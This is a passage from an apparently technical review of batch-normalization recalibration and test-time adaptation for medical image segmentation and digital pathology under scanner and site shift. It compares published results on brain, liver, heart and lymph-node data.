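Tent lowered Dice on the tissue slides, where the new site had cost only 3.3 points to begin with. It also lowered Dice on the whole tumour, which includes the swelling around the core. Yu and colleagues explain that this swelling has diffuse edges that look different from centre to centre, so a method that rewards confidence shrinks the outline toward the core. On liver CT, Tent improved the overlap but made the boundary error much larger. They link this to differences in reconstruction and slice thickness. (The liver and brain tumour tests used 3D networks, and the others used 2D images.)

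A large loss of accuracy at the new site didn't always lead to a large recovery. Tent recovered most of the loss on the enhancing tumour and about half on chest X-rays, but only 3.2 of 23.5 points on the liver. However, each row comes from a single pair of datasets, and the transfers Dong and colleagues studied show how much results can differ between pairs within one task. The liver figure also comes from only 20 target scans.

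### An early test on brain tumours

Researchers have adapted segmentation networks through their BN layers, without the training scans, since at least 2021. In *Adapting Off-the-Shelf Source Segmenter for Target Medical Image Segmentation*, Liu, Xing and colleagues (2021) used brain MRI slices from a public collection of 285 patients. They gradually moved the BN statistics from the stored values to those of the new images, while training the network to make more confident predictions and penalizing changes to the learned scale and shift.

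The two shifts tested were between tumour types and between MRI sequences, not between hospitals. Adapting a network trained on aggressive tumours to slower-growing ones raised its Dice score from 58.4% to 61.9%. Adapting a network trained on one MRI sequence, T2, to three others raised its score from 22.6% to 57.8%. Without adaptation, the T2 network was almost useless on two of the three, scoring below 7%.

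The study doesn't report results for recalibration alone, but one variant comes close. It drops the confidence objective, leaving only a loss that penalizes changes to the scale and shift. Both start at their trained values, so under the published formulas they should stay there while only the statistics change. This variant scored 60.8% on the slower-growing tumours and 56.6% on the other sequences, which would mean that the statistics account for most of the gain. But the second score is surprisingly high, because tissue that is bright on T2 is often dark on T1, and recalibration can't undo such a reversal in a channel. The training may therefore have changed more than the formulas indicate.

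### What could explain the disagreements

Weak baselines account for some of the variation. Among the 24 pairs Dong and colleagues tested, recalibration raised Dice in eight of the ten that started below 60%, but in only eight of the 14 that started higher. In MedSeg-TTA, Tent gained between 3 and 9 points on tasks that started below 70% and at most 2.4 on the rest. A low score leaves more room for improvement and can mean that the scanner shift is large. But a network may also score poorly for reasons that new statistics can't fix, such as too little training data. Comparing its scores at the original and new sites would distinguish a scanner shift from these other problems, although scoring it at the new site requires some labels.

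Batch size and slice order could matter as much. Each heart in the M&Ms collection has about 10 to 13 slices, so a batch of ten in scan order comes from one or two patients, while a shuffled batch would come from nearly ten. Ten slices from one heart may provide little more information than one independent image. The heart's share of the picture also changes along the scan, so a few neighbouring slices can have very different statistics from the whole. If Huang recalibrated on single slices or a few neighbouring ones, this could explain the losses even on Canon scans, but the draft doesn't report the batch size.

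A shuffled batch may also flatter the method, since a clinic that adapts during the working day receives one patient's slices together.

Some of the reported gains are probably too high because researchers tuned their methods on labeled images from the new sites. Li and colleagues chose their 80% blend this way, and Wu and colleagues set three parameters of their own method using the Philips scans, one of the three heart test sets. Huang chose 28 copies per slice after comparing scores on the test vendors' scans. Full recalibration is less prone to this problem because it has no blend or learning rate to tune, though researchers must still choose a batch size.

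A setting chosen without using the test cases may not be the best one for them. In their study of EATA, Wang and colleagues used separate labeled cases to choose the number of training steps that harmed the outlines least. They chose one step for the prostate and two for the heart, but three would have been best for both on the test cases.

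## Cross-hospital tests: statistics from one 3D scan or one patient

Dong and colleagues attributed the need for different blends in different transfers to the instability of single-image statistics. A CT or MRI scan contains many slices, so it should give steadier statistics than a single image. But segmentation software rarely processes a whole scan at once, so the statistics may come from only one slice or a small block of the scan.

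### Slices, patches and sequences

A 2D network processes a scan slice by slice, so each BN layer can compute its mean and variance from a single slice. As with the heart scans, these values vary from slice to slice. For example, a slice through the top of the head contains more air and less brain than one through the middle.

A 3D network usually works on blocks called patches because a whole scan doesn't fit into memory. *nnU-Net* (2018) introduced a widely used program that sets up and trains segmentation networks automatically. For liver CT, the paper lists a typical scan of 482 × 512 × 512 voxels and a patch of 128 × 128 × 128, or 1.7% of the scan. Brain tumour scans are smaller, so a patch of the same size covers about two thirds of one. Statistics from a single patch therefore describe most of a brain scan but only a small part of a liver scan.

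Suppose healthy tissue has a mean response of 10 and a lesion 14, each with a standard deviation of 2, and each patch is normalized with its own statistics. In a patch that is 1% lesion, a typical lesion voxel gets a normalized value of 1.94. If half the patch is lesion, the same voxel gets 0.71. In a patch that lies entirely inside a large lesion, it gets 0, the same value a typical healthy voxel gets in a patch with no lesion.

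An MRI exam usually includes several sequences, which show the same tissue with different contrast. Networks commonly take the sequences as separate input channels. The first convolution combines these channels, so the mean of each later channel reflects all the sequences. If a sequence is missing and the software replaces it with zeros, all of these means can change. For a network that takes one sequence at a time, pooling statistics from different sequences would cause the same problem as pooling them from two scanners.

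### Why a whole volume takes many passes

Whole-volume statistics would normalize every patch the same way, but computing them requires a separate pass over the patches for each BN layer. For the first layer, the software runs all the patches through the first convolution and adds up the responses and their squares. It has to recalibrate the layers in order, and it has the first layer's statistics only after processing the last patch, so it must go through all the patches again for each later layer. A small 3D network with ten BN layers needs ten passes to measure the statistics and an eleventh to make the prediction, although the early passes can stop partway through the network.

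Saving each layer's output would avoid the repeated work, but a layer with 32 channels produces about 16 gigabytes of output for the liver scan above. This problem occurs only once per site when recalibrating on a cohort, but would occur with every scan when recalibrating per patient.

Most software therefore uses a shortcut. The simplest is to normalize each patch with its own statistics, which assumes that they match those of the whole scan. Another is to combine the patch statistics from one pass, using Wu and Johnson's formula for batches. This is exact for the first layer but only approximate for deeper ones, because the network normalized each patch separately before computing their inputs. A site can also shrink the scan until it fits into one patch. This gives exact statistics for the shrunken scan, but shrinking removes fine texture, so the statistics suit only a network trained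 at that resolution.

### Patches that disagree

With per-patch statistics, a network can make different predictions for the same voxel in two overlapping patches. Buglakova, Archit and colleagues (2025), in *Tiling artifacts and trade-offs of feature normalization*, measured this on 3D microscope images of tumour organoids (small lab-grown tissue cultures), plant tissue and mouse embryos. They compared the two predictions for the region shared by each pair of overlapping patches, leaving out the margins where a patch's edge can affect the result. The typical Dice score between the two predictions was 89% on the organoids, 95% on the plants and 84% on the embryos. With stored statistics, the predictions matched exactly.

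Because the tissue and the microscope were the same in both predictions, only the surroundings can explain the difference. Larger overlaps don't remove it, since every voxel in a patch contributes to the mean. nnU-Net averages overlapping predictions, with more weight on the centre of each patch, which smooths over the seams but doesn't correct either prediction.

The choice of statistics can also affect the same networks' accuracy when the equipment stays the same. The table gives Dice scores on the organoids for the boundaries between cells and the matrix (the material around the cells).

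| Network and statistics | Cell boundaries | Matrix |
|---|---|---|
| BN, stored statistics | 49% | 82% |
| BN, each patch's own statistics | 75% | 61% |
| Instance normalization | 75% | 61% |
| Batch renormalization | 73% | 85% |

Switching the BN network to per-patch statistics raised the score on the boundaries by 26 points and lowered it on the matrix by 21. Buglakova and colleagues explain that structures larger than a patch are affected most. A patch full of matrix is effectively a batch with only one class, so normalization subtracts the signal that identifies the matrix.

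### Instance normalization

Instance normalization computes a separate mean and variance for each image $i$ and channel $c$, over all $V$ positions:

$$\mu_{ic}=\frac{1}{V}\sum_{v}x_{icv},\qquad \sigma^2_{ic}=\frac{1}{V}\sum_{v}(x_{icv}-\mu_{ic})^2$$

Recalibrating a BN network on one image uses the same arithmetic as instance normalization, but an instance-normalized network was also trained this way. Suppose two patients in a training batch have channel means of 10 and 14. BN subtracts their average, 12, from both, which leaves means of −2 and 2, and later layers can learn to use that difference. Instance normalization gives both patients a mean of 0, so the network has to learn from patterns within each image. If a hospital recalibrates the BN network on the second patient alone, that patient's mean also becomes 0, and the network loses a difference it may have learned to rely on.

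Batch normalization (BN) and instance normalization are identical in training when each batch contains one image. Buglakova and colleagues trained this way, which is why the second and third rows of the table agree. Their BN network trained only with per-patch statistics but then had to predict with stored ones. The same mismatch may explain why BN with one image per batch did poorly in *Comparing Normalization Methods for Limited Batch Size Segmentation Neural Networks* (2020), while instance normalization reached a Dice score of 96%.

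Batch renormalization removes the mismatch by changing training rather than prediction. Training starts with batch statistics and gradually moves to the running averages used in prediction. When Buglakova and colleagues applied networks trained on embryos to the plant images, the Dice score for cell nuclei was 36% with BN, 50% with instance normalization and 50% with batch renormalization. Fixed statistics from the embryos thus worked as well as statistics computed from the plant images. In this test, instance normalization seems to have outperformed BN because it used the same kind of statistics in training and prediction, rather than because it adapted to the new images. However, the plant test set was a single volume, and results on microscope images may not hold for patient scans.

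### Why nnU-Net uses it

nnU-Net adopted instance normalization because of limited memory, not because of scanner shift. *Automated Design of Deep Learning Methods for Biomedical Image Segmentation* (2019) explains that large patches leave room for only two per batch in most of its 3D networks, and that BN performs poorly with such small batches. It therefore uses instance normalization in all its networks. The default appears to be unchanged, since Buglakova and colleagues still named nnU-Net in 2025 among the tools with this kind of patch artifact. A hospital that runs a default nnU-Net model has no stored statistics to replace, because the network already computes new ones on every patch.

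nnU-Net's developers nevertheless went back to BN when they expected a scanner shift. Isensee, Jäger and colleagues (2020), in *nnU-Net for Brain Tumor Segmentation*, report an observation from their entry in a contest on M&Ms, the multi-vendor heart collection. Training on more strongly altered images closed the gap to other scanners, but only in networks with BN. They then tried both layers on brain tumours, with five patches per batch. On held-out training cases, instance normalization had a slightly higher mean Dice score (87.1% against 86.8%). On the contest's separate validation cases, BN was ahead by 85.2% to 84.7%. They submitted only BN networks and won.

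These differences are too small to show which layer is better, and nobody had established that the validation cases came from different scanners. Still, the results count against the idea that a network needs each patient's own statistics to work on a new scanner. If training covers enough variation in brightness and contrast, stored statistics may work just as well.

### What a patient's own statistics depend on

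Computing statistics separately for each patient prevents other patients in a batch from affecting the result. The statistics then come entirely from that patient's scan, so the model's outline of a lesion depends on what else the scan contains. The outline of an unchanged lesion can differ if a repeat scan has a wider field of view or if the patches start at a different position.

Recalibration is a particular concern for follow-up scans because, as the lesion-burden example showed, the model may outline a lesion less completely as it grows and so underestimate its growth. A clinic could reduce this risk by computing one set of statistics from all of a patient's scans on the same machine and using it for every visit, but it would have to reprocess the earlier scans whenever a new one arrived.

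Experiments can separate the scanner's effect from the patient's by holding either the scanner or the patient constant. The overlapping patches isolated the effect of the surroundings in a similar way. Tests of scanner shift are harder to interpret because data from a new scanner usually also come from new patients.

### BEN: the same organ at different field strengths

Healthy laboratory rodents of one species have very similar brains, so anatomy varies little between their scans. In *A generalizable brain extraction net (BEN) for multimodal MRI data*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) trained a 2D network on 243 mouse scans from an 11.7-tesla magnet to separate the brain from the surrounding tissue. They adapted it with AdaBN, the cohort version of recalibration, which computes the statistics from a whole dataset rather than from one animal.

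| Change in rodent scans | Dice, source-only | Dice, BEN without new labels |
|---|---|---|
| 11.7 to 9.4 tesla | 42% | 97% |
| 11.7 to 7 tesla | 81% | 95% |
| 9.4 to 7 tesla | 61% | 91% |
| T2 to three other MRI types | 40–77% | 93–95% |

These are among the largest gains reported for any method that includes recalibration. Yu and colleagues had already rescaled the brightness of every scan, so a simple difference in grey level can't explain the failures of the source-only network. The task also avoids most of the known dangers of recalibration, because every scan contains a brain of similar size and there is no lesion burden to distort the statistics. The gains may not come from recalibration alone, because BEN can also retrain itself on the outlines it is most confident about.

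Yu and colleagues state that AdaBN alone can't adapt a network to another species, whose scans differ in brain shape and structure as well as in brightness. To reach a Dice score of 95%, the mouse network needed two labeled scans for rats, three for humans and five for marmosets or macaques. Yu and colleagues also advise users to choose adaptation scans that represent the new group, including any brain injuries, but a single patient's scan can't represent a whole group.

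### UNISELF: one slice at a time

Zhang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *UNISELF*, tested statistics from individual slices in a network that outlines the small areas of brain damage caused by multiple sclerosis. They trained it on 21 scans of five people, all from one scanner, with four MRI sequences. At prediction time, the network computes new statistics for each input, which consists of three neighbouring slices from every available sequence.

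It also processes the scan along three directions, with eight flips and rotations for each, which gives 24 votes per voxel. A voxel with more than 16 votes counts as lesion, and the lesion then expands to include connected voxels with more than seven votes. Because each voxel's votes come from slices in three directions, voting probably also evens out some of the differences in statistics from slice to slice.

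Zhang and colleagues compared stored and slice statistics in the same BN-trained network, using scans of 138 people from 13 machines, none of which had supplied training data. Slice statistics gave better results. Networks trained with instance normalization did about as well as the BN-trained network with slice statistics, so the type of normalization used in training made little difference here. This differs from the microscopy result, perhaps because BN training used batches of 12 slices, whose statistics were closer to those used in testing. Only 45 of the 138 people had expert outlines. For the other 93, the researchers measured agreement with two existing programs, which may make similar mistakes.

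The clearest evidence that new statistics can correct a change in the images comes from scans of the same people with one sequence removed. The FLAIR sequence shows these lesions best. Training for all the networks below included scans with missing sequences, and the test scans came from the training scanner. The first two rows show another research group's method, which Zhang and colleagues trained once with each kind of layer.

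| Network | Dice, all sequences | Dice, without FLAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison method, BN | 65.9% | 48.4% |
| Comparison method, instance normalization | 65.0% | 56.4% |
| UNISELF | 66.4% | 57.4% |

BN scored slightly higher with all sequences and eight points lower without FLAIR. Anatomy and lesion burden were identical in the two tests, so the change in input must explain the difference. Stored statistics did worse because they averaged over every combination of sequences in training, much like statistics computed on a batch from two scanners. The result is weaker evidence about an ordinary scanner shift, in which all the sequences are present but look slightly different.

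Some of the study's other evidence is weaker than it looks. Zhang and colleagues plotted the means and variances of the normalized features and found that scans grouped by site when the network used stored statistics, but not when it normalized each slice with that slice's own statistics. This normalization sets every channel's mean to 0 and its variance to 1, so the groups had to disappear whether or not the network had adapted usefully. Also, the significance test for switching to slice statistics on the training scanner used 122 scores from only 14 people.

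Multiple sclerosis also suits the method because the lesions usually fill a small part of a slice and barely affect its mean. A large brain tumour or a lung full of fluid would affect the mean much more. The study doesn't test whether slice statistics worsen results for the patients with the most disease.

### Single-case methods for brain tumours

Other methods adapt to a single brain scan but do more than replace the model's normalization statistics. In *On-the-Fly Test-time Adaptation for Medical Image Segmentation*, Valanarasu, Guo and colleagues (2022) normalize each layer with the current scan's statistics and then apply a new scale and offset. A second network, trained beforehand on many medical images, computes the scale and offset from the scan. The main network learns to work with them during training, so neither network needs retraining at the hospital.

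They tested brain tumour networks on MRI sequences that the networks hadn't trained on. When networks trained on T1 were tested on contrast-enhanced T1, the Dice score for the whole tumour rose from 48.7% to 60.7%, compared with 57.4% for Tent. From FLAIR to contrast-enhanced T1, it rose only from 24.4% to 24.9%. These two sequences show fluid and swelling very differently, and no common scale and offset can make them match. Since the method also changes the training, we can't tell how much of the 12-point gain from T1 came from the new statistics.

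*Uncertainty-aware feature mapping and adaptive inference for brain tumor segmentation* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a network that outlines tumours when the contrast-enhanced sequence is missing. The network is adapted to each patient with a few rounds of entropy minimization, the second step of Tent. The method's description doesn't include recomputing the means or variances, so the results aren't evidence for recalibration.

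Adaptation raised the average Dice score by a modest 1.5 points when the network moved from the 2021 to the 2023 edition of a public tumour collection. The adapted score is 87.9% in the paper's results table but 89.0% in its text, with the same gain in both. On the 2021 edition, the gain was half a point in one table and zero in another. The editions may differ in patients as well as scanners, so this test doesn't separate the effects of the two. Liu and colleagues warn that more confident predictions could omit a very small tumour altogether, though they didn't see this happen.

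### Adapting the image instead of the statistics

In *Test-time adaptable neural networks for robust medical image segmentation*, Karani, Erdil and colleagues (2020) use the patient's anatomy to guide the adaptation, so that it isn't mistaken for a scanner effect. They place a small network of three convolutional layers in front of the main segmentation network and retrain only the small network for each new scan. It can change the contrast of the image but can't move or remove organs.

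The guide is a separate network that has learned what plausible outlines look like. The researchers trained it to repair correct outlines that they had damaged by copying blocks to the wrong places. At the new site, the main network produces an outline and the guide repairs it. The small network then changes the image's contrast so that the next outline comes closer to the repaired one. This cycle repeats hundreds or thousands of times.

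| New data | Dice, no adaptation | Dice, adapted | Dice, trained on the new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, T1, another site | 75.3% | 80.0% | 89.6% |
| Brain, T2 instead of T1 | 8.3% | 73.3% | 86.7% |
| Prostate, Zurich | 76.9% | 79.0% | 81.7% |
| Prostate, PROMISE12 collection | 78.6% | 85.8% | 83.4% |
| Heart | 74.4% | 74.2% | 80.6% |

In the T2 test, the small network could learn to correct the reversed contrast between T1 and T2, which recalibration can't do. To do this, it also needed an average map of where each brain structure usually lies. On the other datasets, training on artificially altered images helped more than the adaptation did. Before any adaptation, this training raised the score for the first brain dataset from 58.8% to 75.3% and the scores for the two prostate datasets by about 18 points each.

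Karani and colleagues also tested how much of the network to adapt. When they retrained all of it, the Dice score fell to 67.1% on the first brain dataset and 60.6% on PROMISE12. The predicted outlines looked more plausible but followed the edges of the organs less closely. When they again retrained only the small network, but with the correct outlines as the guide, the brain score reached 83.1%. This was still below the 89.6% from training on the new site's own scans, so changing the contrast couldn't fix everything, even with a perfect guide.

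Adaptation took about an hour for the first scan from a new site and 12 minutes for each later one, while recalibration only has to run the network forward. The method assumes that new patients have the same kinds of anatomy, healthy or diseased, as the training patients. If a surgeon has removed part of an organ, for example, the guide may treat a correct outline as damaged and push the network to fill in the missing part.

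## Cross-hospital tests: finding tumour in digitized tissue slides

Pathology software often cuts a slide into small patches and classifies each one as tumour or normal. The share of tumour patches in a batch can distort the target statistics, as the share of fatty livers did on ultrasound. Even so, recalibration has produced some of its largest gains at real hospitals on tissue slides, but a newer, much larger benchmark found a small loss.

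### Camelyon17 and its five centres

Camelyon17 is a public collection of lymph-node slides from breast-cancer patients at five Dutch medical centres. Breast cancer often spreads to these nodes first, so pathologists search them for tumour cells. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) report in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* that three centres used the same 3DHistech scanner model, one used a Hamamatsu and one a Philips. Moving a network between two of the 3DHistech centres changes the staining and the patients, while any other move also changes the scanner model.

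Scanners add to the differences caused by staining. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues, 2025) states that the optics affect sharpness, the light source affects contrast, and each manufacturer's software compresses and processes images differently.

A change of scanner alone can sharply lower a network's performance. In *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection*, Aubreville (2021) trained networks to find dividing cells in breast tumours. Their average F1 score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.683 when the training and test images came from the same scanner and 0.325 when the training images all came from one other scanner.

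### A gain of 28 points

Eastwood and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, on Camelyon17 patches from one hospital and tested it at the other four. It classified 99.3% of patches correctly at the training hospital but 55.8% at the others, little better than guessing. The researchers then recalibrated it with different numbers of unlabeled patches from each new hospital.

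| Patches per class | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None (source-only) | 55.8% | 40.8 points |
| 5 | 82.6% | 14.7 points |
| 50 | 83.7% | 13.7 points |
| 500 | 83.9% | 13.5 points |
| Over 15,000 | 84.0% | 13.5 points |

Ten patches, five from each class, gave nearly the whole gain. Estimating the target mean from so few patches introduces sampling error, but the stored mean was apparently so far off that this error hardly mattered. The standard deviation between training runs was higher, however, at 2.2 points with ten patches compared with 0.5 with the full set.

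Recalibration recovered about two thirds of the lost accuracy, but the network still misclassified 16% of patches from the new hospitals, compared with 0.7% from the hospitals it was trained on. Eastwood and colleagues' method, which retrains the weights to match stored histograms, raised accuracy to 89.7% with all the patches but only to 84.5% with ten.

The fall in calibration error came almost entirely from the rise in accuracy. If a network is overconfident throughout, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. On that assumption, average confidence was 96.6% before recalibration and 97.5% after recalibration with the full set. A pathologist would still have seen very high confidence from a network that misclassified one patch in six.

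Using equal numbers of tumour and normal patches also helped. Recalibration ignored the labels, but the researchers needed them to pick five patches of each class. The full set was balanced too, because this version of Camelyon17 has equal numbers of both classes. A clinic can't balance its patches without labels. If 2% of them contained tumour, a random batch of ten would have no tumour 82% of the time. A larger sample would still have about 2% tumour patches rather than the proportion in the training data.

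Eastwood and colleagues recommend their method for hospitals whose imaging and staining differ but whose cancer rates are similar. Similar cancer rates aren't quite enough for a patch classifier, because the share of tumour patches also depends on how much of each node the cancer fills and which parts of the slide the software selects.

### The same centres with a stronger network

Chattopadhyay, Gehlot and Singhal (2022), in *FUSION*, also tested recalibration on Camelyon17, using a different convolutional network, EfficientNet-B0, trained on data from one centre. They trained one version only on rotated copies of the patches, and another also on copies with random changes in hue, saturation and brightness. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on tumour and normal patches, across the other four centres. Guessing would score 50%.

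| Statistics | Trained without colour changes | Trained with colour changes |
|---|---|---|
| Stored (source-only) | 53.4% | 84.0% |
| Each batch's own, batches not representative | 52.9% | 53.1% |
| Each batch's own, batches representative | 85.8% | 91.0% |
| Whole test set | 85.9% | 91.5% |
| Stored, blended with a single patch | 68.4% | 90.4% |
| FUSION | 86.6% | 93.1% |

Recalibrating on the whole test set gained 32.5 points for the first network and 7.5 for the second. The centres, the architecture and the recalibration method were the same, so the difference comes from training. Varying the colours during the second network's training had already corrected most of what recalibration would otherwise have fixed. Using both methods still worked best, which suggests that the artificial colour changes didn't cover every difference between the centres.

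Unrepresentative batches erased the benefit of colour training, reducing the second network from 84.0% to 53.1%. Chattopadhyay and colleagues attribute this drop to batches that lack some classes. The result fits the fatty-liver and photograph experiments, where accuracy on a one-class batch fell to about that class's share of the training images, which would be 50% with two equally common classes. A site that processed one slide at a time could easily create such batches, since many lymph nodes contain no tumour.

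The single-patch blend avoids most of this danger. It uses Schneider and colleagues' formula with $N=20$, so the new patch has a weight of 1/21 and its tumour content hardly changes the statistics. For the network trained with colour changes, this gave 90.4%, close to the 91.5% from the whole test set. For the weaker network, it recovered less than half of the gain, because such a small weight can't correct a large shift.

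FUSION itself runs the new patches through the network twice. The first pass collects a running average of the batch statistics. The second normalizes every response with both the target and the stored statistics and mixes the results:

$$y=\gamma_c\left[w\,\frac{x-\mu_t}{\sqrt{\sigma_t^2+\epsilon}}+(1-w)\,\frac{x-\mu_s}{\sqrt{\sigma_s^2+\epsilon}}\right]+\beta_c$$

Chattopadhyay and colleagues chose the weight $w$ by comparing four values between 0.6 and 0.9. A clinic would need labels to do the same, so FUSION's small lead over ordinary recalibration may not hold in practice.

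They also found that the number of batches in the first pass mattered more than the size of each batch, and they suggest that the running average is the reason. If the average moves a tenth of the way toward each new batch's statistics, 35% of its starting value remains after ten batches and 1% after 44. A site that stops early therefore keeps part of the old statistics.

Recalibration was less reliable for outlining tumour. For a segmentation network trained at another of the five centres, it raised the Dice score by 7.6 points at one new centre and by 2.4 and 3.6 points at two others, but lowered it from 50.5% to 41.0% at the fourth. FUSION limited that loss to 2.5 points. Scores varied widely between training runs, with standard deviations of up to 14 points for the source-only model, so the smaller gains are uncertain. A different amount of tumour per image may explain the loss at the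 fourth centre, but the study didn't test this.

### A benchmark of 2,958 runs

Bahumanya, Harshith and colleagues (2026) reported much less favourable results in *Explanation Stability of Test-Time Adaptation in Computational Pathology*. They compared 16 adaptation methods with an unadapted baseline, using two convolutional networks and three transformers. The networks were trained on PatchCamelyon, another collection of lymph-node patches, and adapted to each of the five Camelyon17 centres. A further test used nine classes of colorectal tissue. The researchers repeated each combination five or seven times, for 2,958 runs in all.

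On average, recalibration lowered AUC by 0.016 and raised calibration error by 0.010. These averages understate its effect on the convolutional networks, because they include transformers, which have no stored statistics to replace. The numbers of runs show how to separate the two groups. Recalibration accounts for 174 runs, 84 of them on convolutional networks. If it changed nothing in the other 90, the average changes for the convolutional networks were

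$$-0.016\times\frac{174}{84}\approx-0.033,\qquad +0.010\times\frac{174}{84}\approx+0.021$$

A loss of 0.033 means that about three more in every hundred pairs of a tumour patch and a normal patch are ranked in the wrong order. This figure is an average over two networks and both kinds of tissue. One run in six used colorectal slides, so a large loss on those slides could hide a gain at some lymph-node centres.

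### Why the results disagree

Some of the disagreement arises because the studies used different measures of performance. Eastwood and colleagues measured accuracy, which depends on the threshold, while AUC depends only on the order of the scores. In the earlier example, healthy tissue gives a mean response of 0 and diseased tissue 4, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 2. If a new scanner adds 4 to every response, the source-only network calls nearly everything diseased. Its accuracy on a balanced set falls from 97.7% to 51%, but its AUC stays at 0.998. Recalibration restores the accuracy and leaves the AUC unchanged, so a study that measured only AUC would miss the benefit.

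However, calibration error does depend on the level of the scores, and in the benchmark it rose slightly after recalibration. If the source-only networks had been failing as badly as the one in this example, recalibration should have greatly reduced the error, as it did for Eastwood and colleagues. The benchmark networks were therefore probably much closer to correct before adaptation. No method raised their average AUC by more than 0.001, which also suggests this.

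The choice of training data may be one reason. The PatchCamelyon patches come from an earlier Camelyon collection, whose slides came from two of the five Camelyon17 centres, so those two centres were hardly new to the networks.

Recalibration has little to offer a source-only network that already performs well, and it can still introduce errors. In *FUSION*, the network trained with colour changes already scored 93.3% at one centre, and recalibration added only 1.4 points. Small differences in tumour share, sampling or image preparation could affect the score by more than that.

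The 28-point gain came from a network that performed close to chance, and no hospital should use such a network. For a model trained well enough to sell, the 7.5-point gain in *FUSION* or the small loss in the benchmark is a more realistic guide.

### Changes in the explanation maps

The benchmark's main subject was how adaptation changes explanation maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affected a prediction. Pathologists can use them to check whether a network relied on tumour cells or on something irrelevant, such as a fold in the tissue. The main technique, integrated gradients, gradually changes a blank image into the real one and adds up how strongly each pixel affects the prediction along the way.

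Bahumanya and colleagues compared the maps for the same patch before and after adaptation. Their stability index averages six measures of similarity, including the overlap of the most important fifth of the image, and equals 1 if nothing changed. Recalibration had the lowest average of any method, at 0.786. It scored 0.633 on ResNet-50, 0.479 on EfficientNet-B3 and 1.000 on all three transformers, and it changed the maps more than any other method on each convolutional network. CoTTA and RoTTA, two methods that keep updating the network as images arrive, still ranked worse overall because they also changed the transformers slightly.

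A changed map may be an improvement, because a successful correction should change the map when a new stain has made the network respond to the wrong features. Bahumanya and colleagues make the same point and treat the index as a reason to look more closely. T3A, which adjusts only the final classifier, left every map unchanged but lowered AUC by 0.134, so unchanged maps don't show that a method is safe.

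Tent's result on ResNet-50 in the benchmark is hard to explain. Tent, as its developers describe it, also replaces the stored statistics, so it should change the maps about as much as recalibration does. It did on EfficientNet-B3, with an index of 0.482, but on ResNet-50 its index was 0.895, compared with 0.633 for recalibration. The benchmark may have handled the statistics differently for the two methods on ResNet-50. Until someone resolves this, the comparison between recalibration and Tent deserves less weight than the comparison with no adaptation.

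### Foundation models without stored statistics

Most new pathology systems use a foundation model, a large network trained on many slides without labels for any particular diagnosis. It converts each patch of a slide into a list of numbers, called features, and developers train a small classifier on these for each task. Filiot and colleagues note that recent foundation models are mostly vision transformers. These have no batch-normalization statistics for a hospital to recompute.

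Transformers normalize within each image, but this doesn't remove the scanner's influence, because rescaling one image's features can't undo a change in colour or sharpness that affects some features more than others. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025), a patch's features predicted its medical centre more accurately than its tissue source or cancer type. When classifiers erred, they tended to confuse a patch with patches of another class from the same centre.

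That paper introduced a robustness index, which Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025) developed into a benchmark in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*. For each patch, the software finds the patches with the most similar features. It counts those of the same class from another centre, $n_{\text{class}}$, and those of another class from the same centre, $n_{\text{centre}}$:

$$R=\frac{n_{\text{class}}}{n_{\text{class}}+n_{\text{centre}}}$$

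Filiot and colleagues report this index for ten foundation models on Camelyon slides. The best model, GenBio-PathFM, scored 0.86, while UNI2-h scored 0.54 and Phikon-v2 scored 0.02. When they grouped patches by their Phikon-v2 features, the groups partly matched the medical centres but were unrelated to whether a patch contained tumour. Patches from the three centres with the 3DHistech scanner fell into one group, while those from the Hamamatsu centre and the Philips centre each formed their own. The scanner therefore seems to have affected the features more than the staining did.

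Phikon-v2 was also one of the transformers in the benchmark of adaptation methods, where it had a perfect stability index under recalibration. It got this score only because recalibration had nothing to change in the model, which remained as sensitive to the scanner as before.

This sensitivity also affects predictions. Carloni and colleagues scanned lung-cancer specimens on six machines and used five foundation models to predict whether each tumour had a mutation in the EGFR gene, which can guide treatment. The standard deviation of a specimen's predicted score across scanners averaged 32% to 45% of its mean score. This ratio becomes very large when the mean is near zero, so a few specimens may have raised the average. Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues also tested rescanned slides in *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models* (2026). AUC stayed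 largely stable, but calibration shifted with the scanner. As in the British mammography data, a new threshold for each scanner might correct much of such a shift.

### Correcting features with paired scans

A developer can apply the idea behind recalibration to a foundation model's output. If a scanner shifts every patch's features by roughly the same amount, subtracting that amount should remove the scanner's effect. Filiot and colleagues plotted the features of the same tissue from seven scanners and found clouds of similar shape in different positions, as a constant shift would produce.

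Estimating the offset from each hospital's ordinary slides would bring back the problem of tumour share, since different patients also have different average features. Sharma and Tapadiva found this kind of loss with blood cells. Pathology has a way around it that CT and MRI lack, because a laboratory can put the same glass slide through two scanners without involving the patient again. Let $z_i^{\text{old}}$ and $z_i^{\text{new}}$ be the features of the same tissue region on the two scanners. The corrected features of a new patch are

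$$z' = z-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(z_i^{\text{new}}-z_i^{\text{old}}\right)$$

Each difference is between measurements of the same piece of tissue, so the amount of tumour in the sample can't be mistaken for a scanner effect. Tumour regions may still shift by a different amount from normal ones, in which case the average shift would fit neither exactly.

In *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models*, Hou and Huang (2026) tested this correction on 48 slides, each scanned on five machines. They compared it with their own method, SlideRuler, which also uses other regions of the slide as controls. SlideRuler matches each control region to similar regions from the original scanner and measures how far its features have shifted. A formula learned from paired scans then predicts the shift in the region of interest from the typical shift in the controls. A new site needs to scan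 the slide only once.

The table shows the average distance between a region's features on a new scanner and on the original one, where 0 would be a perfect correction. For unseen scanners, the mean correction uses the average shift of the other scanners.

| Foundation model and scanner | No correction | Scanner mean | SlideRuler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prost40M, scanner in the paired data | 18.7 | 11.3 | 11.5 |
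| Prost40M, unseen scanner | 18.7 | 15.9 | 13.9 |
| DistillPath, scanner in the paired data | 17.6 | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| DistillPath, unseen scanner | 17.6 | 15.8 | 14.7 |

When the paired data included the scanner, subtracting its mean worked about as well as SlideRuler. Subtracting the mean removed 39% of the distance for one model and 21% for the other, so a constant offset explains only part of the difference between scanners. SlideRuler was better for an unseen scanner, where no exact mean was available.

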